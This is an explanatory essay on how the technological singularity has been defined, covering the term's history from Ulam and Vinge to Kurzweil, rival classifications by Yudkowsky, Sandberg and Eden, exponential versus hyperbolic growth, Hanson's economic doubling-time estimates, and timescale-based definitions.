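# Definitions of the technological singularity: timescales, prediction horizons and human values

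## Where does the word "singularity" come from, and what has it been used to mean?

The technological singularity is a supposed transition after which technology changes human life too fast or too deeply for earlier expectations to hold. Most writers connect it with artificial intelligence (AI), particularly machines more intelligent than people. Some define it by the speed of change, others by the impossibility of foreseeing what comes after it, and others by a process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. The modern idea dates from the 1950s, and the phrase "technological singularity" from the early 1980s.

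Almost every discussion of the singularity also mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) describes AGI as a future system that reasons at a human level in any discipline, whereas today's narrower systems handle only some. Superintelligence is more capable still, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Danaylov, *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, 2012). His definition applies equally to a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Writers on the singularity usually treat AGI as a stage that could come before it rather than as the same event, as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*.

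In 2026 several heads of technology companies said that the singularity was near or had begun. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said nearly the same thing on a podcast three days later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of them had defined the word.

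Commentators therefore had to supply their own definitions, which differed. Live Science defined the singularity as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) argues that we are not, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. That is a good reason only if the singularity requires machines that improve themselves. Someone who defines it by the limits of prediction could accept the article's claims about current systems and still think Altman was right.

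### Two borrowed ideas

In everyday English a singularity is something odd or one of a kind. Writers on technology took the word from mathematics and physics, where it has narrower meanings.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a proper value. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and at x = 0 it is undefined. If x is the number of years left before some date and 1/x is the amount of technology in the world, then technology grows without limit as the date approaches. This growth is still predictable, because anyone who has the formula can calculate how much technology there will be a year or an hour before the date.

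A black hole has both a singularity and an event horizon, which are easy to confuse. According to general relativity, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite at the singularity, in the black hole's centre, much as 1/x does at zero. The event horizon is a boundary some distance out from the centre. Nothing inside it can escape, not even light, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. The curvature at the horizon is finite, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. In an account of how the metaphor came to be applied to human affairs, the Long Now Foundation distinguishes the horizon from the singularity and cites Stephen Hawking's remark that our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity.

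A mathematical singularity concerns the size of some quantity, while a horizon concerns what an observer can find out, and either can occur without the other. Computing power might grow rapidly along a curve that everyone can forecast. Or a single invention might leave people unable to predict the next decade, even though no measurable quantity had come close to infinity.

Most writers who apply the word to technology seem to have black holes in mind. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a briefing for policy makers, traces the term to black holes rather than mathematics, and uses the event horizon to explain why the singularity would be a break in history. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg complains that the mathematical associations have done harm, because people assume that a technological singularity requires an infinite quantity and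 then dismiss it as unphysical. Few writers, if any, think it plausible that progress will become infinite. Some growth models do contain a point where it does, but Sandberg reads this as a sign that the model no longer applies there, just as the infinities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of a singularity is older than the word. The first entry in Danaylov's list of definitions is from 1847, when an editor named R. Thornton wondered whether calculating machines, once perfected, might think of a plan to remedy their own defects.

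The word "singularity" traces back to the mathematician John von Neumann, through an account by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The word here refers to acceleration and a break in human affairs, and Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines.

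Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann is only one sentence long. He gives no date, does not put the words in quotation marks, and does not make clear which of them first used "singularity". In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam says he wrote his first draft in haste to meet a deadline, although he also expected to have time for changes (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957). Later writers have made the remark more definite than it was. Eden says von Neumann forecast the arrival of a singularity, but Ulam wrote only of an appearance of approaching one. Danaylov repeats an "alleged" definition in which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", words that are not in Ulam's sentence.

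Eden's view that the term came from black holes is certainly right about the later usage, but perhaps not about von Neumann's. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, a branch of mathematics that von Neumann and Ulam both knew well. It means a point near which a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, within any neighbourhood of the point, however small. Von Neumann may have meant that, or a loose image, or something else.

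In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The essential idea for Good is this feedback, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. Danaylov notes that Good never used the word "singularity" for it.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined Good's machines with von Neumann's word. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives as its earliest example a short piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the same piece as his first use of the idea in print. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable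 as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The essential feature is that people before the transition cannot understand the future beyond it. Vinge's image conflates two parts of a black hole, because it places at the centre the impenetrability that an outside observer would find at the horizon.

Ten years later, the emphasis had moved to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He allowed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement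 of the human brain. The essay still includes unpredictability and great speed, but as consequences of superhuman intelligence. In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, Vinge granted that von Neumann had foreseen an unknowable future much as he had, but said they differed on the cause, which for Vinge was the creation of something smarter than human beings.

By then, other people were using Vinge's word to mean something else. A 1989 story by M. Stiegler in the magazine *Analog* credits him with the idea of a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This version leaves out superhuman minds and defines the singularity by how much change people can absorb.

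The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Danaylov quotes him as defining the singularity as a future period in which change is so rapid and its impact so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition rests on the pace of change and the depth of its impact, and does not mention a limit on prediction. It also makes the singularity a period rather than a point, as Vinge had described it.

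### Attempts to sort the definitions

Within two years of Kurzweil's book, "singularity" had gained so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the prospects and risks of AI, tried to separate them. He identified three schools of thought and described a modest core claim and a stronger claim for each.

According to the school of accelerating change, technological change speeds up because new technology helps create more technology, so people are wrong to expect roughly as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when new inventions, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in this school.

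The event-horizon school notes that humans have been the most intelligent creatures on Earth for about a hundred thousand years, and that all social and technical progress has come from human brains. It argues that technology that improves on those brains will produce a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, just as nobody could predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at its level.

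The core claim of the third school, the intelligence explosion, is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. A person with an improved brain would probably start designing the next improvement. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. Yudkowsky named Good and himself as advocates.

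Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. In his example, someone extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, under which no such prediction is possible. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, under which progress would outpace the old curve once minds that run at the speed of transistors took over the research. The strong event-horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. If the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict a rapid climb to superintelligence.

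The argument seems right, and it allows a person to believe consistently that technology is accelerating, that smarter-than-human minds would be hard to foresee, and that they would help to build their successors. The problem arises when a writer combines a precise date from one strong claim with a total transformation from another.

Yudkowsky's classification of Vinge is less convincing. He lists Vinge only as an advocate of the event horizon thesis, which he calls the original meaning of the word. Danaylov objects that Vinge belongs equally to the intelligence explosion, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this objection. In it, Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and later also says that its essence is an "intellectual runaway".

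Yudkowsky also thought that a definition of the singularity needs premises and a conclusion to count as a thesis. He applied this test to an older proposal, which defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down, and asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition. The test is useful but harsh, because a definition may identify something worth measuring before anybody has a theory of it.

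Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was more inclusive, and his survey lists nine meanings. Several concern growth: accelerating change in general, technology that speeds the development of better technology, an intelligence explosion, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. The survey also includes the arrival of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, and the moment of fastest growth, which Yudkowsky had rejected. Another meaning is a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation, such as one in which artificial minds succeed human ones. The last is a "complexity disaster", a crisis that arises because growing interconnection brings growing instability along with its benefits.

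Sandberg thought the major groupings were the same three that Yudkowsky had described, and credited Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. He added distinctions that apply to all nine meanings. A singularity might be local, as when one machine or small group leaps ahead, or it might involve the whole economy. It might unfold at the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human life or of history. Writers also differ on whether what matters is a single event or the long trend leading up to it. Two people can therefore agree that the singularity is an intelligence explosion when one means an afternoon in one laboratory and the other means several decades of worldwide growth.

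Which evidence is relevant depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used. Researchers have collected long historical series, such as population or economic output, to see whether the rate of change is rising. Sandberg points out that these series are relevant to meanings that involve an ongoing large-scale process, but probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. For example, a chart of the past two centuries may clearly show acceleration without settling whether a machine could redesign itself.

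Eden instead looked for what the definitions share. He had edited a collection of essays with colleagues in 2013, and he concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Authors choose very different quantities, including intelligence, computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic output and the flow of energy through a gram of matter. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which may last hours or decades. The 2013 definition left out superintelligence because the editors took it to be implied.

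This conclusion depends heavily on the word "careful". Eden himself traces the modern sense of the term to Ulam's sentence, which includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The same is true of Stiegler's version. Eden counts the physicist Eric Chaisson as a critic of the singularity. Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step would matter more than earlier ones in the evolution of complex systems. He would be a believer under a looser definition, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

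Even where all three elements are present, Eden found that the word "singularity" was used for two quite different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, and overcome disease and ageing. He blamed much of the confusion in public debate on people's failure to say which one they meant.

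### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Acceleration appears in nearly every account, and it covers at least two kinds of growth that lead to different places.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Savings that earn 7 per cent a year double about every ten years, whatever the balance. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity. Each time the quantity doubles, its percentage rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. The table compares the two kinds of growth when the first doubling takes ten years in both.

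| Doubling | Size, compared with the start | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: time since the start | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2nd | 4 times | 10 years | 20 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| 3rd | 8 times | 10 years | 30 years | 2.5 years | 17.5 years |
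| 4th | 16 times | 10 years | 40 years | 1.25 years | 18.75 years |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 10 years | 100 years | about 7 days | 19.98 years |

The hyperbolic quantity never gets past the twentieth year, because its doublings become so short that infinitely many of them fit in before that date, when the formula gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and 1/x behaves the same way near zero. The exponential quantity also becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date. No date on its curve stands out, because each stretch is a scaled-up copy of the one before. An argument that the singularity will come in a certain year because technology grows exponentially therefore needs another premise, a threshold that makes that year special.

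The historical record may fit a series of exponentials better than either curve. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson studied estimates of total world output over the past two million years and got a good fit from three exponential stretches. These seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. A single hyperbola fitted worse. On this reading, the growth rate was roughly steady within each era and jumped between eras, with each jump taking less than one doubling time of the older economy. If a shift to a new form of organisation counts as a singularity, there have been several already.

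These numbers come from a fitted model, and those for early periods are necessarily rough. Still, the eras differ greatly on the scale of a human life. An economy that doubles every 909 years grows by about 4 per cent in fifty years, too little for a farmer to notice between childhood and old age, while one that doubles every 6.3 years does so in less time than a child spends at school.

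## What does it mean to define the singularity by a timescale?

Some writers define the singularity by a timescale, saying it occurs when a specified amount of change takes less time than a specified human period, such as a lifetime, a generation or the time a legislature needs to pass a law. People live differently in an economy that doubles during a childhood than in one that doubles in nine centuries. This type of definition does not require superhuman minds or a limit on prediction, although a writer may add either as a cause or a result of the speed.

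Suppose that a change would take T years at the normal pace, that progress speeds up by a factor of s, and that the human reference time is R years. The change then takes T/s years, and the transition occurs when T/s is less than R, or equivalently when s is greater than T/R. For example, a century of change (T = 100) fits inside a 25-year generation if progress runs more than four times as fast as normal, and inside a single year if it runs more than a hundred times as fast.

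Anyone who uses the definition has to decide what T and R stand for. The change might be as large as the end of ageing, or it might be small. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the teaching organisation Singularity University uses the word for the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. If the change is a percentage change, such as a doubling of output, exponential growth never crosses a threshold of this kind, because its growth time is constant. The reference time can be anything from a lifetime down to the hours a government has in a crisis. The ratio between the two times also matters, because "less than a lifetime" covers both a change that takes seventy years and one that takes a week, and few people would want to give both the same name.

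### A lifetime as the measure

The comparison with a human life is older than the modern idea of the singularity. In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that important changes used to take much longer than a lifetime, but that in his own day the time they took was "considerably shorter" than one. According to his preface, the chapter began as a lecture at the Harvard Business School and was first published in 1931, more than 25 years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann.

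Whitehead estimated how long several kinds of change had once taken. Mountains took something like a million years to rise, and the climate took about five thousand to shift. A people took around five hundred years to outgrow its territory and move into new land, and new technologies such as metalworking or the taming of animals came at least five hundred years apart. He saw practically no technical advance west of Mesopotamia between AD 100 and 1400, a great advance by 1700, and a rush of inventions between 1780 and 1830. Writers on political theory, economics and education since Plato had all assumed that children would live much as their parents did. Whitehead thought his was the first period in which this assumption was false, and that education therefore had to prepare people for new conditions.

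These are rough estimates, and Whitehead does not say what makes a change important. His chronology also doesn't show steady acceleration, since he thought that the principles of technology stayed remarkably uniform from 1830 to 1890. Whitehead did not call such change a singularity, but his remark shows a problem with any loose timescale definition. If important change within a lifetime is enough, the world had crossed the threshold by 1931, and perhaps a century earlier, when fifty years were enough to bring in steam power and machinery. A definition meant to pick out a future event therefore has to require a larger change or a shorter time.

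*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) mainly argues that AI needs a new design based on how organisms develop, and discusses the singularity near the end. Erden defines the singularity as a period of greatly accelerated technological advance in which major breakthroughs come "within extremely short timescales" and together cause a fundamental shift in the human condition within a timeframe relevant to one person's lifespan.

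The definition contains two timescales, one for the separate breakthroughs and a much longer one for the shift they add up to. The longer one is rather vague. A 60-year shift would presumably count, because someone born at its start could live to see the end. It is less clear whether a 120-year shift would count if people alive at its start enjoyed only the first benefits.

Erden also says that by the end of the process many of humanity's material problems will have been solved within very short periods, "often understood to be as brief as days or weeks". He does not say who understands them this way. He probably means that each problem takes days or weeks to solve, in which case the whole transition could still last for decades, consistent with the definition. If he meant that all the problems together take a few weeks, the reference to a lifespan would be pointless, because the transition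 would be shorter than almost any human reference time.

Erden looks for what is common to definitions of the singularity that stress technological change and its effect on the biological side of human life. He excludes definitions that are mainly economic or sociological, such as Hanson's economics of the singularity and Francis Heylighen's work on a "global brain" formed by people and their networks. The group he keeps is odd, since it includes Good, whose argument concerned machines that design better machines, and Vinge, who thought that superhuman intelligence was essential and speed only a consequence. An account based on the pace of breakthroughs probably does not capture what those two had in mind. Excluding the economists also leaves out the longest series of measurements.

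Erden narrows the claim further in two footnotes. In one, he takes no position on whether progress can grow without limit, level off, or follow a succession of S-curves, in which each technology rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens. He is interested in how the acceleration begins and what happens before any levelling off. In the other, he treats infinite acceleration as an idealisation that stands for a critical threshold where rapid and fundamental shifts occur, much as in a phase transition.

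Yet Erden also holds that the singularity would be nothing new in kind. In his view, it would continue an acceleration that began with evolution and has been especially visible in technology since at least the Industrial Revolution. He proposes that this acceleration comes from reuse, since evolution builds new capabilities out of processes that already work and inventors combine existing inventions into new ones. Technology also helps people gain knowledge, which leads to more technology. He calls these "recursive improvement processes" and expects the singularity to result directly from them.

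A process can cross a critical threshold while continuing an old trend if the threshold comes from outside the process. A child, for example, can grow past a pencil mark on a door frame without any change in how the child grows. On a timescale definition, the threshold is the human lifespan. This makes the continuity claim coherent, but it does not fit the comparison with phase transitions, because the temperature at which water freezes depends on the water itself, while the point at which technological change overtakes a lifetime depends partly on how long people live.

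### How fast, and for how long

Definitions often give only the pace of change during a transition or only the transition's length, but the amount of change is the product of the two. If progress ran at ten times its normal pace for a month, the world would get ten months of progress, which most people might not notice. If it kept up that pace for ten years, the world would get a century of progress.

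The futurist David Wood limits how long the singularity can take. His definition, as Transpolitica gives it, has four parts: an unprecedented break in human history, AI systems comprehensively more intelligent than people as the trigger, a change that lasts at most perhaps a decade once it starts, and outcomes practically impossible to foresee. He does not state a pace, so the reader has to infer one from the size of the break and the decade allowed for it.

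Wood connects the time limit to urgency. He argues that if people wait to react until superintelligent AI exists, it will probably be too late, because humans will no longer be in control. The ten-year limit does not show this by itself, since ten years is long enough for two or three elections and a good deal of legislation. His conclusion depends on who has control during the decade, which comes from the part of his definition about intelligence.

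In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also used duration to classify "takeoffs", his term for the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He chose these ranges based on what people could do in each. During a slow takeoff, governments would have time to debate, experiment and set up new institutions. A moderate one would leave time for some response but little for careful study, and a fast one would be over before anyone could deliberate.

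The same transition can therefore be a singularity for one writer and too slow for another. Forty years from human-level AI to superintelligence would be a slow takeoff for Bostrom and longer than Wood's decade, but it could fit within the lifespan that Erden allows. A takeoff is also a change in machines, and its length does not determine how quickly anything else changes. Superintelligence might arrive within a week while hospitals, power stations and houses stayed the same for years.

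Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse specify both a pace (ten times normal) and a duration (a decade). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring "a century in a decade", meaning that all the developments one would expect by 2125 at roughly the past century's rate would happen within ten years.

They illustrate it by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. On this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon less than four years later. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

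MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if everything sped up together, history would take the same course, only sooner. Problems arise because some things do not speed up, such as human thought, learning and conversation, and institutions with fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to technology changing at its usual rate while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The fact that people do not speed up with technology seems to be the best reason for including a human reference time in the definition.

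They argue that such a decade is likely because of how fast research effort is growing. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows at least 25-fold a year. Once the two are equal, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. Their model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With both included, total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. Even in their conservative scenario it rises ten-million-fold, which in the model yields more than three hundred years of progress.

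How much AI could speed up research depends heavily on whether thinking can replace experiments. Drug trials take time however clever the researchers are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant intelligence would make it possible to choose better experiments and learn more from old data, and that simulations could replace some physical tests. They then raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold to be safe. That allowance is an assumption, and so is the idea that AI will come to match the whole of human research, which they thought likely within two decades. Their conclusion that a century of progress in a decade is "more likely than not" depends on both assumptions.

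### Doubling times from the economic record

Hanson tried to estimate the pace of a future transition from the three eras of growth described earlier, which he called growth modes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output. His 2008 article for a general audience, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, used rounder numbers.

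| Era | Doubling time, preferred model of 2000 | Doubling time, article of 2008 | Doublings during the era, article of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years | 10 so far |
| Next era, if there is one | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month | not stated |

The two figures for industry measure different things. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, while 6.3 years is the doubling time that his curve approaches in the long run. He attributed the gap to the world still being in the middle of a slow transition from farming to industry.

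Hanson extrapolated from the number of times the doubling time had halved at each earlier transition. He got 7.9 halvings from foraging to farming and 7.2 from farming to industry. His third case was the transition from the growth of animal brains to the growth of foraging populations. Maximum brain size had doubled about every 34 million years, which gave 7.3 halvings. Halving 6.3 years that many times in each case yields a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow more than sixty-million-fold in a year.

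So the forecast rests on three cases, or two without the one that compares brain size with economic output. Hanson also had little data on the foraging era, with only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. He called the three results remarkably precise, but agreement among three numbers is weak evidence that a fourth will be similar.

The forecast also depends on the choice of model. Hanson tried another curve, which splits the industrial revolution into two steps and fits the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. The same method then gives a next doubling time of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, and the historical data are not enough to determine which is right. Legislators could still pass a budget for an economy that doubled in four years, startling as that would be, but an annual budget would mean little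 if the economy doubled every 18 days.

When Hanson (1998) first announced the idea to a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a doubling time of one month to four years. The final version of the paper, dated December 2000 (Hanson, 2000), reduced this to days, though its abstract says the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

The 2008 article also contains an error. It says that each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before, so an economy that now doubles every 15 years would come to double in a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and 15 years divided by 60 is three months. The published range fits only if the calculation starts from the older model's doubling time of 6.3 years.

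Hanson did test his method once. Using only data up to 1900, the two-step curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The curve he preferred predicted 22-fold, largely because it put the main shift to industry some forty years too late. He concluded that such models predict growth rates better than dates. That is a fair result, but the industrial era was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the curves can extend a mode that has already begun, which is easier than predicting one that has not.

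Others have been cautious about this evidence. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modelled the same kind of series wrote that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may reveal no more than verbal debate would. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight historical trends deserve in forecasts, and whether to look at the long acceleration or the recent slow growth. Hanson's printed article has him "expect" a more dramatic break than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he said afterwards that his last draft had only allowed that a break might come, and that it might be just as dramatic as those two.

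Hanson's 2008 article distinguishes how fast the economy grows in a new era from how long the transition to that era takes. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. If a future switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and two years later it might have grown a million-fold. He thought the most likely cause was machines able to do most human mental work, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

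He uses "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends that is followed by very rapid change. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both qualify, so the next singularity would be at least the third.

World output is easier to measure than the human condition, but it can miss changes that people would call enormous. The 2008 article reports that output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, with no visible effect from any single technology, even though the contraceptive pill, the personal computer and the internet all arrived in those years. This steady growth also fits poorly with Hanson's preferred curve, in which the economy is still speeding up toward a doubling time of 6.3 years.

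### The choice of reference time

If progress ran at ten times its normal pace, 25 years of change would take two and a half years, which is less than a four-year electoral term. A government that served a full term would see 40 years of change. The table gives the speed-up at which 25 or 100 years of change would fit inside each of several human reference times.

| Human reference time | Speed-up needed for 25 years of change | Speed-up needed for 100 years of change |
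|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (80 years) | none | more than 1.25 times |
| Generation (25 years) | anything above normal | more than 4 times |
| Electoral term (4 years) | more than 6.25 times | more than 25 times |
| Annual budget (1 year) | more than 25 times | more than 100 times |

A definition that required 25 years of change within a lifetime would not distinguish a singularity from ordinary progress, because the normal pace already meets it. At ten times the normal pace, a century of change takes ten years, which is shorter than a generation but longer than an electoral term. Whether a tenfold acceleration counts as a singularity therefore depends on the amount of change and the period one chooses.

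One objection is that the choice of timescale and amount of change is arbitrary. If the transition occurs when important change happens within a lifetime, it follows from Whitehead's remark that it had occurred by 1931. If it occurs when a century of change happens within one annual budget cycle, it requires a hundredfold acceleration. Picking a different row can move the date by more than a century, so the date seems to reflect the interests of the person who picks.

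One can reply that those interests are legitimate, because each reference time suits a different practical question. A lifetime is the right measure for judging whether what people learn when young will still serve them when old, which was Whitehead's concern. It also suits a patient who wonders whether a cure will come in time. A generation matters to parents deciding what to teach their children. An electoral term affects whether voters can judge a policy by its results before they vote again, and the time needed to pass a law affects whether regulation can keep up with its subject. In an emergency, the relevant time may be hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis and later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

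The reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a single event. A steady acceleration would overtake some human processes years before others, so there would be a series of transitions. Anyone claiming that the singularity has happened would then need to specify which human process technology has outrun.

Reference times can also change. Legislatures can pass emergency laws in days, and MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building AI tools to help people deliberate and negotiate faster. If a legislature halved the time it needs to pass a law, the speed-up required to outpace it would double. Longer lifespans would instead reduce the required speed-up. If medicine extended life to 160 years, changes that took 150 years would count as fast, which is a strange result for a definition meant to capture how overwhelming change has become.

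The amount of change is harder to settle than the reference time because it has no agreed unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress across fields, so a decade could contain a century of progress even if medicine made none, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. For Erden, who cares about the biological side of human life, such a decade might not qualify. They would disagree even if they used the same reference time and the same facts.

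## Does steadily accelerating progress lead to a singularity?

The historian Henry Adams was extrapolating the speed of progress half a century before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Adams took the rate at which coal extraction doubled as a guide to technology in general, and in 1904 announced a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to human thought. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

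If coal output doubles at regular intervals, its curve never becomes vertical, so Adams needed either a faster kind of growth or some other reason to single out 2025. Ray Kurzweil's far more detailed account has the same difficulty.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil starts from a feedback loop in which people use their tools to make better tools, which shortens the next round of work. In a 2020 anniversary collection of essays, he gives the example of computer design. The first designers drew everything with pen and paper, while later designers use powerful computers and can finish a complex design in a couple of days. He thinks biological evolution works the same way, because DNA provided a way to record its experiments and so sped up everything that followed.

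In a second feedback loop, people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so its percentage growth rate rises too. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth.

Each technology improves along an S-curve, which flattens as the technology nears its limits. Kurzweil argues that engineers then switch to a new method with its own S-curve. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take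 over.

Kurzweil also gives a mathematical model. He assumes that the computing power a fixed sum buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge increases at a rate proportional to that computing power. Knowledge then grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and multiplies the rate at which people learn, the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises as fast as spending does, and the growth is doubly exponential. His published solution for this second case is wrong, because it simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², where t is time, and this grows more slowly than his assumptions imply. The curve he fits to the 49 machines does have the double exponential form.

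The model shows that feedback can produce acceleration, but it assumes that an extra unit of knowledge is always equally useful. If each improvement in computers were harder to find than the last, V could rise steadily or even level off despite the same feedback. Kurzweil's main evidence that this does not happen comes from computing and related fields such as data storage and DNA sequencing, where performance is easy to measure and has improved unusually fast.

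### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

The law's most famous result is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil says the pace doubles roughly every decade, so it would be twice the 2000 pace by 2010, four times by 2020 and 1,024 times by 2100.

The century's total depends on how one counts the progress within each decade. Counting every year at the pace reached by the end of its decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. This is too high, because the pace is lower until the decade ends. Adding up the progress continuously gives (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years.

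| Pace used for each decade | Progress in the 20th century, in years at the pace of 2000 | Progress in the 21st century, in years at the pace of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at the start of the decade | 10 | 10,230 |
| Continuously rising pace | 14.4 | 14,760 |
| Pace at the end of the decade | 20 | 20,460 |

Kurzweil does not show his calculation, but he seems to have used closing rates. His claim that a century of progress would take 25 years also fits this method: ten years at a pace of 2, ten at 4 and five at 8 make exactly 100. Continuous counting gives about 30 years. He put the whole twentieth century at 25 years of progress in the 2001 essay and at about 20 in *Reinventing humanity* (2006). In every row, the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, so the counting method matters less than the assumed doubling.

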